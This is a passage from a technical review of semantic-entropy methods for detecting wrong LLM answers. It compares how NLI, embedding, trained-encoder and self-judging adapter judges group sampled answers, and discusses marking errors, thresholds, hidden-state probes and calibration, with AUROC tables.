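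Farquhar and colleagues worked from single claims and questions about them. They had considered generating each sentence again and comparing the versions, but GPT-4 might write about a person's family in one version and their profession in the next, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves. They tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and marked 45 of the 150 claims in them as false.

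For each claim, a language model wrote six questions, in two batches of three. Its instructions were to make them diverse, to avoid yes-or-no questions and not to use specific facts from the claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The judge grouped these three answers together with the original claim, which helps to reveal a question that GPT-4 has interpreted in an unintended way. With four items, the entropy can take only five values:

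| Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| 2, 2 | 0.69 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |

The claim's final score is the average over its six questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the alternative answers. Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim.

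Even when the judge groups the answers correctly, the choice of questions determines which differences can affect the score. For the claim "She was born in Leeds in 1950", suppose GPT-4 always says Leeds but gives a different year each time. A question about the place has an entropy of zero, and one about the year has an entropy of 1.39. If three of the six questions ask about the year, the claim scores 0.69. If only one does, it scores 0.23, and if none does, the claim looks certain. A question about the decade might also score zero, even if the model is guessing the year.

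Dividing the text into claims has a similar effect. If "She was born in Leeds" and "She was born in 1950" are separate claims, with questions that target each fact, they score 0 and 1.39, and a reader can see which one to doubt. If they are joined in one claim, they get a single average score, and a wrong year makes the whole claim false. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's division into claims in every case, but a text can have more than one reasonable division.

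The instruction to answer in as few words as possible also affects which differences reach the judge. Farquhar and colleagues added it because GPT-4 otherwise gave long and heavily hedged answers. When the question is when someone was born, a model given that instruction may answer with only the year, so the judge gets no evidence of uncertainty about the day.

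## What experiments show about different judges

Researchers have tested judges by comparing their groupings with human labels and by measuring how well the resulting entropy detects wrong answers. A judge that closely matches human groupings may not improve error detection, and one tuned to detect errors may group answers in ways that people would not.

### Agreement with people

Kuhn and colleagues checked their DeBERTa judge against 300 hand-labelled cases each from TriviaQA and CoQA, using answers from a 13-billion-parameter model. The judge's accuracy was 92.7% on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA (95.5% in the main text, 95.3% in the appendix).

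A high accuracy on single comparisons doesn't guarantee correct groups. Suppose ten answers all mean the same, and the algorithm compares nine of them with the first. If each comparison has an independent 7.3% chance of a false split, the ten answers stay together with probability

$$0.927^9 \approx 0.51.$$

A model that always gives the same answer would then get a score above zero about half the time. This is only an illustration, because some of the judge's errors were false merges and a judge that recognises one paraphrase will probably recognise similar ones.

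The accuracy figures also depend on how many of the labelled pairs actually had the same meaning. On CoQA, the judge found an average of 1.27 meanings among ten answers when the largest model was right and 1.77 when it was wrong, so it must have counted most pairs of answers to the same question as matches. If Kuhn and colleagues chose the labelled pairs at random, a judge that called every pair a match would also have scored well.

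When the judge's accuracy fell to 61% at temperature 1.5, semantic entropy also got worse at detecting wrong answers. At high temperatures on CoQA, length-normalised entropy over strings, which needs no judge, detected them better. The strings' probabilities still seemed to carry some information about accuracy, so Kuhn and colleagues attribute semantic entropy's poorer performance to the way the judge grouped the answers.

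McCabe and colleagues had several kinds of judge group GPT-4o-mini's answers to the POTATO questions, then compared the results with one person's groupings. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the language-model judge, because OpenAI was retiring GPT-3.5, which Farquhar and colleagues had used as the judge in their main experiments. The NLI judge was a newer DeBERTa model that was given the answers without the question. The other judges grouped sentence embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins answers within a chosen radius of each other, or HDBSCAN, a variant that adapts to how densely the answers are packed.

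The table gives the results for questions where the person found more than one meaning among the replies. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of replies on which the judge and the person agree. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of pairs joined by the judge that the person also joins, and the share of pairs joined by the person that the judge also joins. Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

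| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NLI model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

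Each measure ranks a different judge best. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is the least useful here because it penalizes false merges only lightly. If a judge put all the replies to a question in one group, its pairwise agreement would equal the share of pairs that really match, and its Fowlkes–Mallows index would be the square root of that share. The square root of 0.66 is 0.81, close to the 0.79 in the row for the widest radius, so that judge was probably merging nearly everything. Its mutual information of 0.27 shows the problem much more clearly.

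When all the replies to a question had one meaning, the NLI model agreed with the person on 89% of pairs, and the language model agreed with the person on 80%. Any disagreement on such a question is a false split, so the language model seems to have been the stricter judge. These figures need some caution, though, because a wider radius should leave fewer false splits, yet agreement for the embedding judges fell from 80% at the second-widest radius to 76% at the widest.

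McCabe and colleagues chose the NLI model for their other experiments because it did about as well as the language model and cost less. They had only one annotator, so they could not measure how often two people would disagree about the same replies. The best judges agree with the annotator on about 85% of pairs, and some of the remaining 15% may be matters of opinion.

These figures are not directly comparable with the two audits of finished groups described earlier. The 94% accuracy of one DeBERTa judge is the percentage of groups, rather than pairs, that were correct. The audit in *Anchor and Check* covered only merged pairs, so it could not find false splits.

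### Small effects on short answers

When answers are only a few words long, changing the judge has had little effect on error detection. Raveendran and colleagues replaced a DeBERTa judge with groups of sentence embeddings and tested both judges on five datasets, using Falcon-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B. They told the models to answer as briefly as possible and gave them five examples. Replacing the judge lowered the AUROC in three of the ten model-dataset pairs and never changed it by more than 0.017, which is smaller than the reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04.

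Across all four models, the embedding version had the best or joint best AUROC of the seven methods in 15 of 20 settings. The advantage is small but fairly consistent. Some of it may come from tuning, because Raveendran and colleagues tuned their own grouping method to predict errors but did not tune the entailment judge.

In *Anchor and Check*, switching from exact match to an NLI judge lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method, but the differences between methods over the full set of tasks changed by no more than 0.4 points. Semantic entropy with ten samples did no better than with five under either judge, so counting paraphrases as different answers cannot explain why the extra samples didn't help.

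Hoche and colleagues note that Farquhar and colleagues also saw limited gains from switching between existing judges, and think this is because none of these judges was suited to the task.

### A judge trained for the task

To test this explanation, Hoche and colleagues separated each uncertainty method into a judge, which compares pairs of answers, and a formula, which turns the comparisons into a score. They then tested the usual judges on pairs with known correct verdicts. The table compares each judge's average similarity with that of the encoder they later trained.

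| Pair | Same answer? | Existing judge | Its similarity | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A right and a wrong answer with the same ending | No | Llama's hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest right answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A full sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

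Different judges score similarity on different scales, so directly comparing 0.91 from one with 0.29 from another is not very informative. A judge needs to score matching pairs higher than conflicting ones. The sentence encoder failed to do this, giving 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other but only 0.36 to matching pairs of a sentence and a bare reference. Its scores depended more on shared wording than on the fact in question.

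The evidence against the NLI model is less complete, because Hoche and colleagues report its scores only for pairs that should match. They also paired the shortest right answer with the longest of up to 20 samples, which makes false splits more likely than with a typical pair. For example, they paired "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that also gives the year in which *The Origin of Species* appeared. A strict entailment judge should separate these answers, so the low score is partly a result of defining "the same meaning" as strict entailment.

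They trained their replacement on 1,720 questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times, and Qwen2.5-32B marked the answers right or wrong. Each training example contained two right answers, $a$ and $p$, and one wrong answer, $n$, to the same question. If $s$ is the similarity of two answers, the training loss for one example is

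$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,n)-s(a,p)+0.2\bigr).$$

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between $a$ and the wrong answer by at least 0.2. Hoche and colleagues computed semantic entropy by treating two answers as having the same meaning when their similarity exceeded 0.5.

They tested the encoder on six other models and six other datasets, with 20 answers per question. Three of the models answered written questions, and three answered questions about images. The encoder improved 120 of 126 comparisons, which covered seven uncertainty scores and 18 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the six failures involved token entropy, a score that uses the encoder to weight words instead of comparing answers. The other three involved kernel language entropy on one set of image questions. Semantic entropy improved in all 18 combinations, though by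 very different amounts:

| Dataset | NLI judge | Trained encoder | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.263 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.231 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.090 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.051 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.031 |
| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.029 |
| Average | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.116 |

About 70% of the average gain comes from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, where the NLI judge did worst. On the other four datasets, the average gain is 0.05. The 126 comparisons reuse the same answers and correctness labels, so they are much weaker evidence than 126 independent comparisons would be.

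Some of the NLI judge's weakness came from turning its probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts, which discarded useful information. Kernel language entropy uses the same DeBERTa model but keeps the probabilities, and it reached 0.747 on TriviaQA, against 0.577 for semantic entropy.

A score computed from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix better measures what the training added. Hoche and colleagues calculated this score with the same encoder before and after training, and the average AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.759. The wrong answers were essential to this gain. When they trained only on pairs of right answers, the AUROC fell to 0.650. When they took the wrong answers from different questions, the encoder could often tell the answers apart by topic alone, and the AUROC reached 0.705. Starting from five other encoders gave similar results, between 0.750 and 0.759.

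The new judge is also much faster. It processes each answer once, whereas an NLI model has to read the answers in pairs. Grouping and scoring the answers to one question took 0.03 seconds instead of 1.18.

### Why the NLI judge did so badly on TriviaQA

Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA in 2023, far above the 0.577 that Hoche and colleagues obtained with a similar judge. Both groups used DeBERTa models trained on MNLI, but nearly everything else differed:

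| | Kuhn and colleagues | Hoche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 30 billion parameters | Three models of about 4 to 7 billion |
| Prompt | Ten examples with short answers | An instruction to answer, with no limit on length |
| Samples per question | 10 | 20 |
| Entropy formula | Plain average over groups | Weighted by probability |
| Test of correctness | Word overlap with the reference | Verdict of Llama-3.1-70B |

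Answer length is probably an important reason. The example answers in the 2023 prompt were as short as "Crawford" and "The Full Monty", which leaves little room for paraphrase or extra detail. Hoche and colleagues let the models answer at any length to test whether a judge could ignore differences in wording.

The results of Raveendran and colleagues support this explanation. Their DeBERTa judge gave AUROCs of 0.784 and 0.791 on TriviaQA with brief answers from two seven-billion-parameter models. These models were no larger than most of those Hoche and colleagues tested, and both groups sampled at temperature 1. So neither small models nor a high temperature is enough to explain a score of 0.577.

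The choice of model also matters. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on four models in *SeSE*, which proposes an uncertainty score based on the structure of a similarity graph. On TriviaQA, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.82 for Qwen-3-4B. Hoche and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.672 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.602 for Mistral-7B and 0.458 for Phi-3.5-mini. None of these groups varied the length of the answers while holding the model fixed, so their results do not show how much of the difference comes from length alone.

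The result for Phi-3.5-mini is slightly worse than chance, which means its right answers tended to receive higher entropy than its wrong ones. This could happen if the model adds more detail when it knows a subject and a strict judge separates answers with different details. The answers did contain useful information about errors, since semantic entropy computed from the same answers with the trained encoder reached 0.843.

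### Did the encoder learn sameness or truth?

The encoder was trained to bring together only pairs of right answers, so it could have learned to recognise plausible answers, place them close together and push the others away. Semantic entropy would then be low when the model was right and high when it was wrong, even if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The AUROC would rise, but the entropy would partly reflect factual information stored in the encoder.

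Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input, and that the loss depends only on similarities between answers. They also show that the encoder can match wrong answers with each other. It gives a similarity of 0.975 to two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France, and 0.980 to two naming Madrid.

This is weak evidence, because each pair has nearly the same words in a different order. Even before training, the encoder rated similarly worded answers as very similar, including ones that contradicted each other. A harder test would compare very different phrasings of the same mistake, and also different mistakes, such as Madrid and Rome. Researchers could also check whether the encoder's vector for a single answer predicts that the answer is right.

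The experiments with images offer better evidence that the encoder learned to recognise answers that mean the same. The encoder receives the question and the answer but not the image. If the question is what colour a bus is, it cannot determine whether "red" is correct, although it may have learned which colours are common. Training still raised the eigenvalue score's average AUROC from 0.676 to 0.731 on the image datasets, compared with a rise from 0.682 to 0.786 on the text datasets. Most of the extra gain on text came from WebQuestions.

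The encoder has probably learned to compare answers, since it improves results even where it is unlikely to recognise which answers are true. Recognising true answers may still explain some of the larger gain on text. It may also explain part of the gain on OKVQA, the image dataset with the largest improvement, because OKVQA's questions require general knowledge as well as the image.

### Marking answers requires another judge

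To calculate an AUROC, researchers have to mark each answer right or wrong, usually by checking whether it matches a reference answer. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeded 0.3. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate consistency with the reference from 0 to 100 and used the highest rating if there were several references. In *SeSE*, GPT-5-mini marked the short answers and also judged entailment in the experiments on long answers.

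These markers make mistakes too, and some are much stricter than others. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of combining several models' answers, compared an automatic marker with human labels on 60 cases. The marker accepted 16 of the 26 right answers and rejected all 34 wrong ones. The ten right answers it rejected all involved a paraphrase, an alternative name or an equivalent unit. The sample deliberately covered several kinds of experiment, so the error rate may not hold for the study as a whole.

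*VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark for finding details in crowded images, found the opposite tendency. Its marker accepts exact matches and sends other answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro. People disagreed with the marker on 64 of 1,800 responses, and in 61 of those the marker had accepted a wrong answer.

Marking errors can lower the AUROC even when the grouping judge is perfect. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers marked wrong really are wrong, and a share $b$ of those marked right really are right. If the marking errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, a true AUROC of $A$ will appear as

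$$\tfrac12 + \left(A-\tfrac12\right)(a+b-1).$$

For example, suppose the marker checks 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and makes a mistake on 10% of each. It marks 26 answers wrong, 18 of them correctly, and 74 right, 72 of them correctly. A true AUROC of 0.80 then appears as 0.70. If half of the 100 answers were wrong, the same error rate would give 0.74. Marking errors also shrink the difference in AUROC between two grouping judges by the same factor, so they can make a better judge look only slightly better.

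In practice, the errors are often related to the score, because the same variation in wording can cause both judges to make mistakes. Suppose a model gives the same correct answer in different words each time. The table shows what an evaluation would record, depending on how each judge treats paraphrases.

| Grouping judge | Marker | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Splits them | Rejects them | High uncertainty on a "wrong" answer, counted as a success |
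| Splits them | Accepts them | High uncertainty on a right answer, counted as a false alarm |
| Merges them | Rejects them | Low uncertainty on a "wrong" answer, counted as a missed error |
| Merges them | Accepts them | Low uncertainty on a right answer, counted as a success |

In the first row, two mistakes combine to look like a success. In the third, the grouping judge is correct but loses credit because of the marker. A higher AUROC can therefore mean that the two judges apply similar standards, not that the grouping judge is better at recognising meaning.

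Kuhn and colleagues tested how different rules for marking answers correct affected their results. They first checked 200 answers per dataset by hand and found their word-overlap rule right on 96% for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. On TriviaQA, requiring an exact match instead reduced the model's measured accuracy from 50.6% to 39.4%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.828. On CoQA, where answers vary more, the AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.675. Grouping answers by meaning then gave almost no benefit, as semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised string entropy fell from 0.014 to 0.002.

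Hoche and colleagues used different language models to mark the training and test answers, so that the encoder could not benefit from learning patterns in one model's marking. They also repeated their tests counting a question as right if most of its 20 sampled answers were right, and the gain for semantic entropy grew from 0.116 to 0.135. But both markers had to match answers to a reference while allowing for paraphrases and extra words. The encoder was trained on labels of this kind, whereas DeBERTa learned a stricter relation from a different dataset, so part of the encoder's advantage may come from having a standard closer to the test marker's.

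One solution is to use the same relation to group answers and to mark them. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, define correctness over the same meaning classes that form the groups. They assume that all right answers to a question belong to one class, so two answers in the same group can never receive different marks. However, if the relation wrongly merged a right answer with a wrong one, the error would affect both the groups and the marks. The assumption also excludes questions such as "Name a continent", which have right answers with different meanings. In their main experiments, the same model generated and evaluated the answers, which raises further questions about using a model as its own judge.

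### Thresholds and other languages

Judges that return a similarity also need a threshold for what counts as a match. Hoche and colleagues tested several for discrete semantic entropy with their trained encoder:

| Similarity needed for a match | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.656 |
| 0.4 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 |
| 0.6 | 0.743 |
| 0.7 | 0.751 |

AUROC differs by 0.095 between the lowest and highest thresholds, almost as much as the 0.112 gained by replacing the NLI judge at a threshold of 0.5. A badly chosen threshold could therefore cancel most of the benefit of a better judge. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results because choosing the best value from the test data would have made the comparison unfair. AUROC was still rising at 0.7, so they did not find the best threshold.

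The encoder's average similarities suggest why stricter thresholds helped. Pairs that differed in the key fact averaged 0.45, so many may have scored above 0.5 and been grouped together. Right answers of very different lengths averaged 0.80, so most could probably still match at 0.7. But a full sentence and a bare name averaged only 0.57, so a threshold of 0.7 might separate them. The best threshold may therefore depend on whether a model mixes short and long answers.

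Raveendran and colleagues tuned their threshold, the largest average distance allowed between the answers in a group and its most central answer. It averaged 0.11 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.23 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Tuning produces groups that help predict errors, but people might not agree that all the answers in a group mean the same. It also makes raw scores hard to compare across models, because the threshold differs between them.

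There is less evidence for languages other than English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy and two other detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their judge was LaBSE, an encoder that represents sentences from many languages in the same space. They treated two answers as meaning the same if their cosine similarity was above 0.75, a threshold they chose after native speakers had evaluated the groupings.

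When the questions were not in English, the detectors' performance often fell much less than the models' accuracy. But Datta and colleagues used only one judge for semantic entropy, LaBSE, so the result does not show whether LaBSE groups answers as reliably in Urdu as in English.

Their marking of answers was also less reliable outside English. On short factual questions, they counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. In a manual check, this rule was correct in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages. Names are a likely source of errors, because a place name can have several spellings in another script. If a model names the right town but spells it differently from the reference, the rule marks the answer wrong. If the spelling also varies between samples, LaBSE may put them in separate groups, and the evaluation would then record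 a correctly detected error even though the model named the right town.

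## Groupings drawn from the model itself

Most of the judges described so far are separate from the model that gave the answers. Some researchers instead ask that model which of its answers match. Others predict its semantic entropy from its internal states, or check whether a grouping makes the model's probabilities agree with how often the model is right.

### Asking the model which answers match

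McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge which of its own answers to the POTATO questions meant the same. When all the answers had the same meaning, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human annotator less often than an NLI model did, so a model does not always recognise its own paraphrases better than another model does.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) use several versions of one model to build a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the evidence gives no reason to choose between. They take a model of seven to nine billion parameters and train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. All five are trained on the same question-answering data, but with different random resamples, learning rates and parts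 of the network to modify. Each adapted model then gives its own probabilities for the next token.

The method builds answers token by token instead of sampling them. It drops a partial answer once the highest probability any adapter gives it falls below the lowest probability any adapter gives some finished answer. It follows at most eight partial answers at a time. Finished answers that differ only in capitals, punctuation or articles count as one candidate.

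The adapters then decide which candidates mean the same. Starting with the most probable candidate, the method compares each new one with the most probable member of every existing group. Each adapter sees the question and both answers, and replies yes or no to whether they "give the same answer to the question". The verdict of adapter $m$ on answers $a$ and $b$ is its probability of "yes" relative to "no":

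$$e_m(a,b) = \frac{p_m(\text{yes})}{p_m(\text{yes})+p_m(\text{no})}.$$

The lowest of the five adapters' verdicts determines the finer grouping. A candidate can join a group only if this lowest verdict is at least one half, so all five must lean towards "yes". If several groups qualify, the candidate joins the one with the highest lowest verdict. The coarser grouping uses the highest verdict, so a single adapter is enough to link two groups, and groups connected through a chain of links also merge.

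The finer grouping only splits the groups of the coarser one, so its entropy is never lower. Suppose a model answers "1 October 1998" seven times and "1998" three times, and the adapters' verdicts on this pair are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The discrete semantic entropy is 0.61 under the finer grouping, which separates the answers, and zero under the coarser one, which joins them.

Manchingal and colleagues use a lowest and a highest probability for each group instead of this entropy. They get these by adding up each adapter's probabilities within the group. They then add the missing probability to the highest figure to allow for answers the search did not produce. The system commits to a group if that group's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other group and is no smaller than the missing probability. Otherwise it presents all the groups still in contention.

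In one example, a passage describes the festival of Diwali and the question is what families make for it. The top first token was "special" for three adapters and "Special" for two, so the first token alone looked uncertain. The search produced five candidates, including "special food" and "special holiday meals". Every verdict was above 0.77, so all five candidates formed one group, and the system correctly committed to it. A strict entailment judge would have separated "special food" from "special holiday meals", because special food need not be a holiday meal.

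### How the self-judged groups compare

The two groupings often differ greatly. The table gives the average number of groups per question and the share of questions with a mixed group, meaning a group with both an answer that matches the reference and one that does not.

| Model and dataset | Finer: groups | Finer: mixed | Coarser: groups | Coarser: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoQA | 2.98 | 30% | 1.41 | 62% |
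| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 3.80 | 60% | 1.01 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B, CoQA | 3.32 | 30% | 1.42 | 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 2.52 | 38% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoQA | 6.88 | 19% | 3.94 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 6.62 | 33% | 1.78 | 62% |

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the coarser grouping puts nearly all candidates together, so semantic entropy would be zero on almost every question. The finer grouping finds 2.52 groups on average from the same verdicts, because it requires a "yes" from all five adapters to match two answers, while the coarser grouping requires only one. The gap also depends on how many adapters a researcher trains, since each extra adapter can only remove matches from the finer grouping and add them to the coarser one.

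Manchingal and colleagues compared the finer grouping directly with groups of sentence embeddings, using Llama's candidates for 500 CoQA questions:

| Judge | Groups per question | Questions with a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, similarity above 0.5 | 1.46 | 66% |
| Five adapters, unanimous | 2.83 | 38% |
| Embeddings, similarity above 0.8 | 3.22 | 31% |

A straight line between the two embedding results would give 39% at 2.83 groups, almost exactly the adapters' figure. By this measure, the adapters do about as well as embeddings would with a threshold set to produce the same number of groups, and they don't require anyone to tune a threshold.

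The measure also overstates false merges. Manchingal and colleagues read the answers to 40 questions with mixed groups. In 31, the merge only looked wrong because the reference answer was worded differently, as with "Five" and "5". Seven did merge answers with different levels of detail, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens", and two were too long to classify. At that rate, about 7% of all the questions would contain a false merge.

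Their experiments use an NLI judge in a rival method, which computes semantic entropy from 16 answers generated by the model without adapters. The table gives the AUROC for detecting Gemma's wrong answers.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, NLI judge | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the adapters' averaged first token | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 |
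| Credal method | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 |

The credal method beats the NLI version in all three settings. However, the score in the middle row, which doesn't group answers, accounts for about 70% of the gain on CoQA, 90% on TriviaQA with the passage and half on TriviaQA without it. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having five fine-tuned adapters, and the comparison does not show that a model groups its answers better than DeBERTa would.

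### The prompt and the task of judging

A model's verdicts on its own answers depend on the wording of the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a judge ten answers at once, with instructions to ignore length, fillers and expressions of confidence. The judge must therefore group "Jupiter" with "I think it's Jupiter", although neither entails the other. It also sorts the answers directly into groups instead of comparing them in pairs, so its verdicts cannot contradict each other.

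The same prompt gives "Paris" and "The capital of France" as an example of a match. This is sensible if the question is where someone was born, but not if it is "What is the capital of France?", because the second reply then only repeats the question. A model following this prompt will group some answers differently than it would if asked to judge entailment, as Farquhar and colleagues do. Both groupings would come from the same model, and its answers don't indicate which prompt to use.

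Judging is also a different task from answering. A model answers by spreading probability over strings, but it judges by reading two finished strings and choosing "yes" or "no". Manchingal and colleagues trained their adapters to answer questions, not to compare answers. A bias toward "yes" would merge more groups without changing any answer's probability, much as a lower similarity threshold would.

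Self-judging may work well when a model is unsure which answer is right but can tell the answers apart. A model that alternates between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D may still recognise them as different mutations. If it has confused the two, however, it may also judge them to be the same, and grouping them together would hide the error. Several adapters offer limited protection because they share one underlying model and can share its mistakes, as Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge. An outside judge also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to coincide with those of the answering model.

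### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) try to avoid sampling ten answers to every question. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To train one, the researchers record the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model gives its most probable answer. They then sample ten more answers, have a judge group them and compute the discrete semantic entropy $H_j$ of each question $j$.

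The probe predicts only whether the entropy is high or low. The threshold $\gamma$ between the two classes is the one that keeps scores closest to their class averages, $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right].$$

A logistic regression then learns to predict the class from the hidden state. After training, it needs only one hidden state per question, with no further samples and no judge.

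On short answers from four models, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. They did almost as well when given the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. In another test, Kossen and colleagues accompanied each TriviaQA question with a passage containing its answer. The average entropy of Llama-2-7B fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without passages.

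The probes also help detect wrong answers, though less well than semantic entropy computed from samples. Kossen and colleagues compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were right. The two kinds performed similarly on familiar datasets, but for short answers on unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes scored 8 to 10 AUROC points higher on average, depending on the model.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that hidden states capture semantic entropy, which they call "an inherent property of the model". They point out that probes predict it more accurately than they predict correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. This is good evidence that semantic entropy is more internal than correctness, but it does not show that it is wholly internal. A judge helped produce every training label by grouping the answers, with DeBERTa used for short answers and GPT-3.5 for long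 ones.

A probe can learn the judge's biases along with the model's uncertainty. If DeBERTa too often puts long answers with the same meaning into separate groups, a probe can predict high entropy by detecting questions that call for long answers. Kossen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many are yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings, so a probe could do well just by detecting the type of question.

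With the NLI judge of Hoche and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini's right answers to trivia questions tended to have higher entropy than its wrong ones. A probe trained with those scores as labels would flag right answers more often than wrong ones if it predicted the scores accurately.

The experiment with added passages does not separate the model's effect on entropy from the judge's. A model that can copy its answer from a passage will give nearly the same answer every time, so its entropy should fall with any reasonable judge. Dividing the scores into high and low also hides some differences between judges. If a second judge raised every score by the same amount, the threshold would rise by that amount too and the labels would not change.

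Even a perfect probe would not group the answers, because it gives one number per question and many different groupings have the same entropy. Seven answers in one group and three in another give an entropy of 0.61 whichever seven they are. Hidden states may carry information about how varied the answers will be without indicating which of them belong together. Grouping answers by the similarity of their hidden states is also unreliable, because Hoche and colleagues found that contradictory answers with the same ending have very similar hidden states.

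A more direct test would keep the sampled answers fixed, group them with a second judge and retrain the probe. Kossen and colleagues used two judges, but never on the same answers. For Llama-2-70B, one judge grouped short answers and the other grouped long answers with about six times as many tokens, so any difference between the probes could come from length.

If probes trained with two judges ranked questions alike, the hidden states would contain a signal that does not depend on which of the two judges is used, but this would not show which grouping is better. If one judge's labels were easier to predict, they might fit the model's internal states better or simply contain less noise. A useful control would be to group the answers by something unrelated to meaning, such as their number of words. If a probe predicted the entropy of those groups equally well, its success with semantic entropy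 would be little evidence about meaning.

Later studies also derive their training targets from groups of outputs. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) thresholds semantic entropy in the same way and trains probes on early, middle and late layers of a model that has just read web search results. It uses the probes only to test whether the model's states contain recoverable information about uncertainty.

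*Beyond Tokens* (2026) predicts the probability of the meaning a sequence expresses, to speed up text generation. In a two-dimensional plot, hidden states formed distinct regions according to this probability. The probability is more specific than entropy because it concerns a particular meaning. But it is a sum over sequences that express the same meaning, so the training data already depend on deciding which sequences do.

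### Calibration relative to a grouping

Another approach starts with a grouping and checks whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions for which its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define this property relative to a function $B$ that assigns each answer to a class, given the question. As in semantic entropy, the probability $\pi_x(k)$ of class $k$ for question $x$ is the total probability of the strings in it. The model's confidence is the probability of its largest class, $k^*$, and it is right if the class of the reference answer $y$, written $B_x(y)$, is the same one. The model is $B$-confidence-calibrated if, among questions with the same confidence, the share it gets right equals that confidence:

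$$\Pr\bigl(B_x(y)=k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr)=c \quad\text{for every confidence } c.$$

The definition allows any function $B$, whether or not its classes correspond to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues say that a model might be calibrated for some choices of $B$ but not others, and try to explain which.

Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the text it should have predicted. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%. Scaling the strings in its largest class down to a total of 0.6, and the others up to 0.4, would lower the average loss by

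$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023 \text{ nats}.$$

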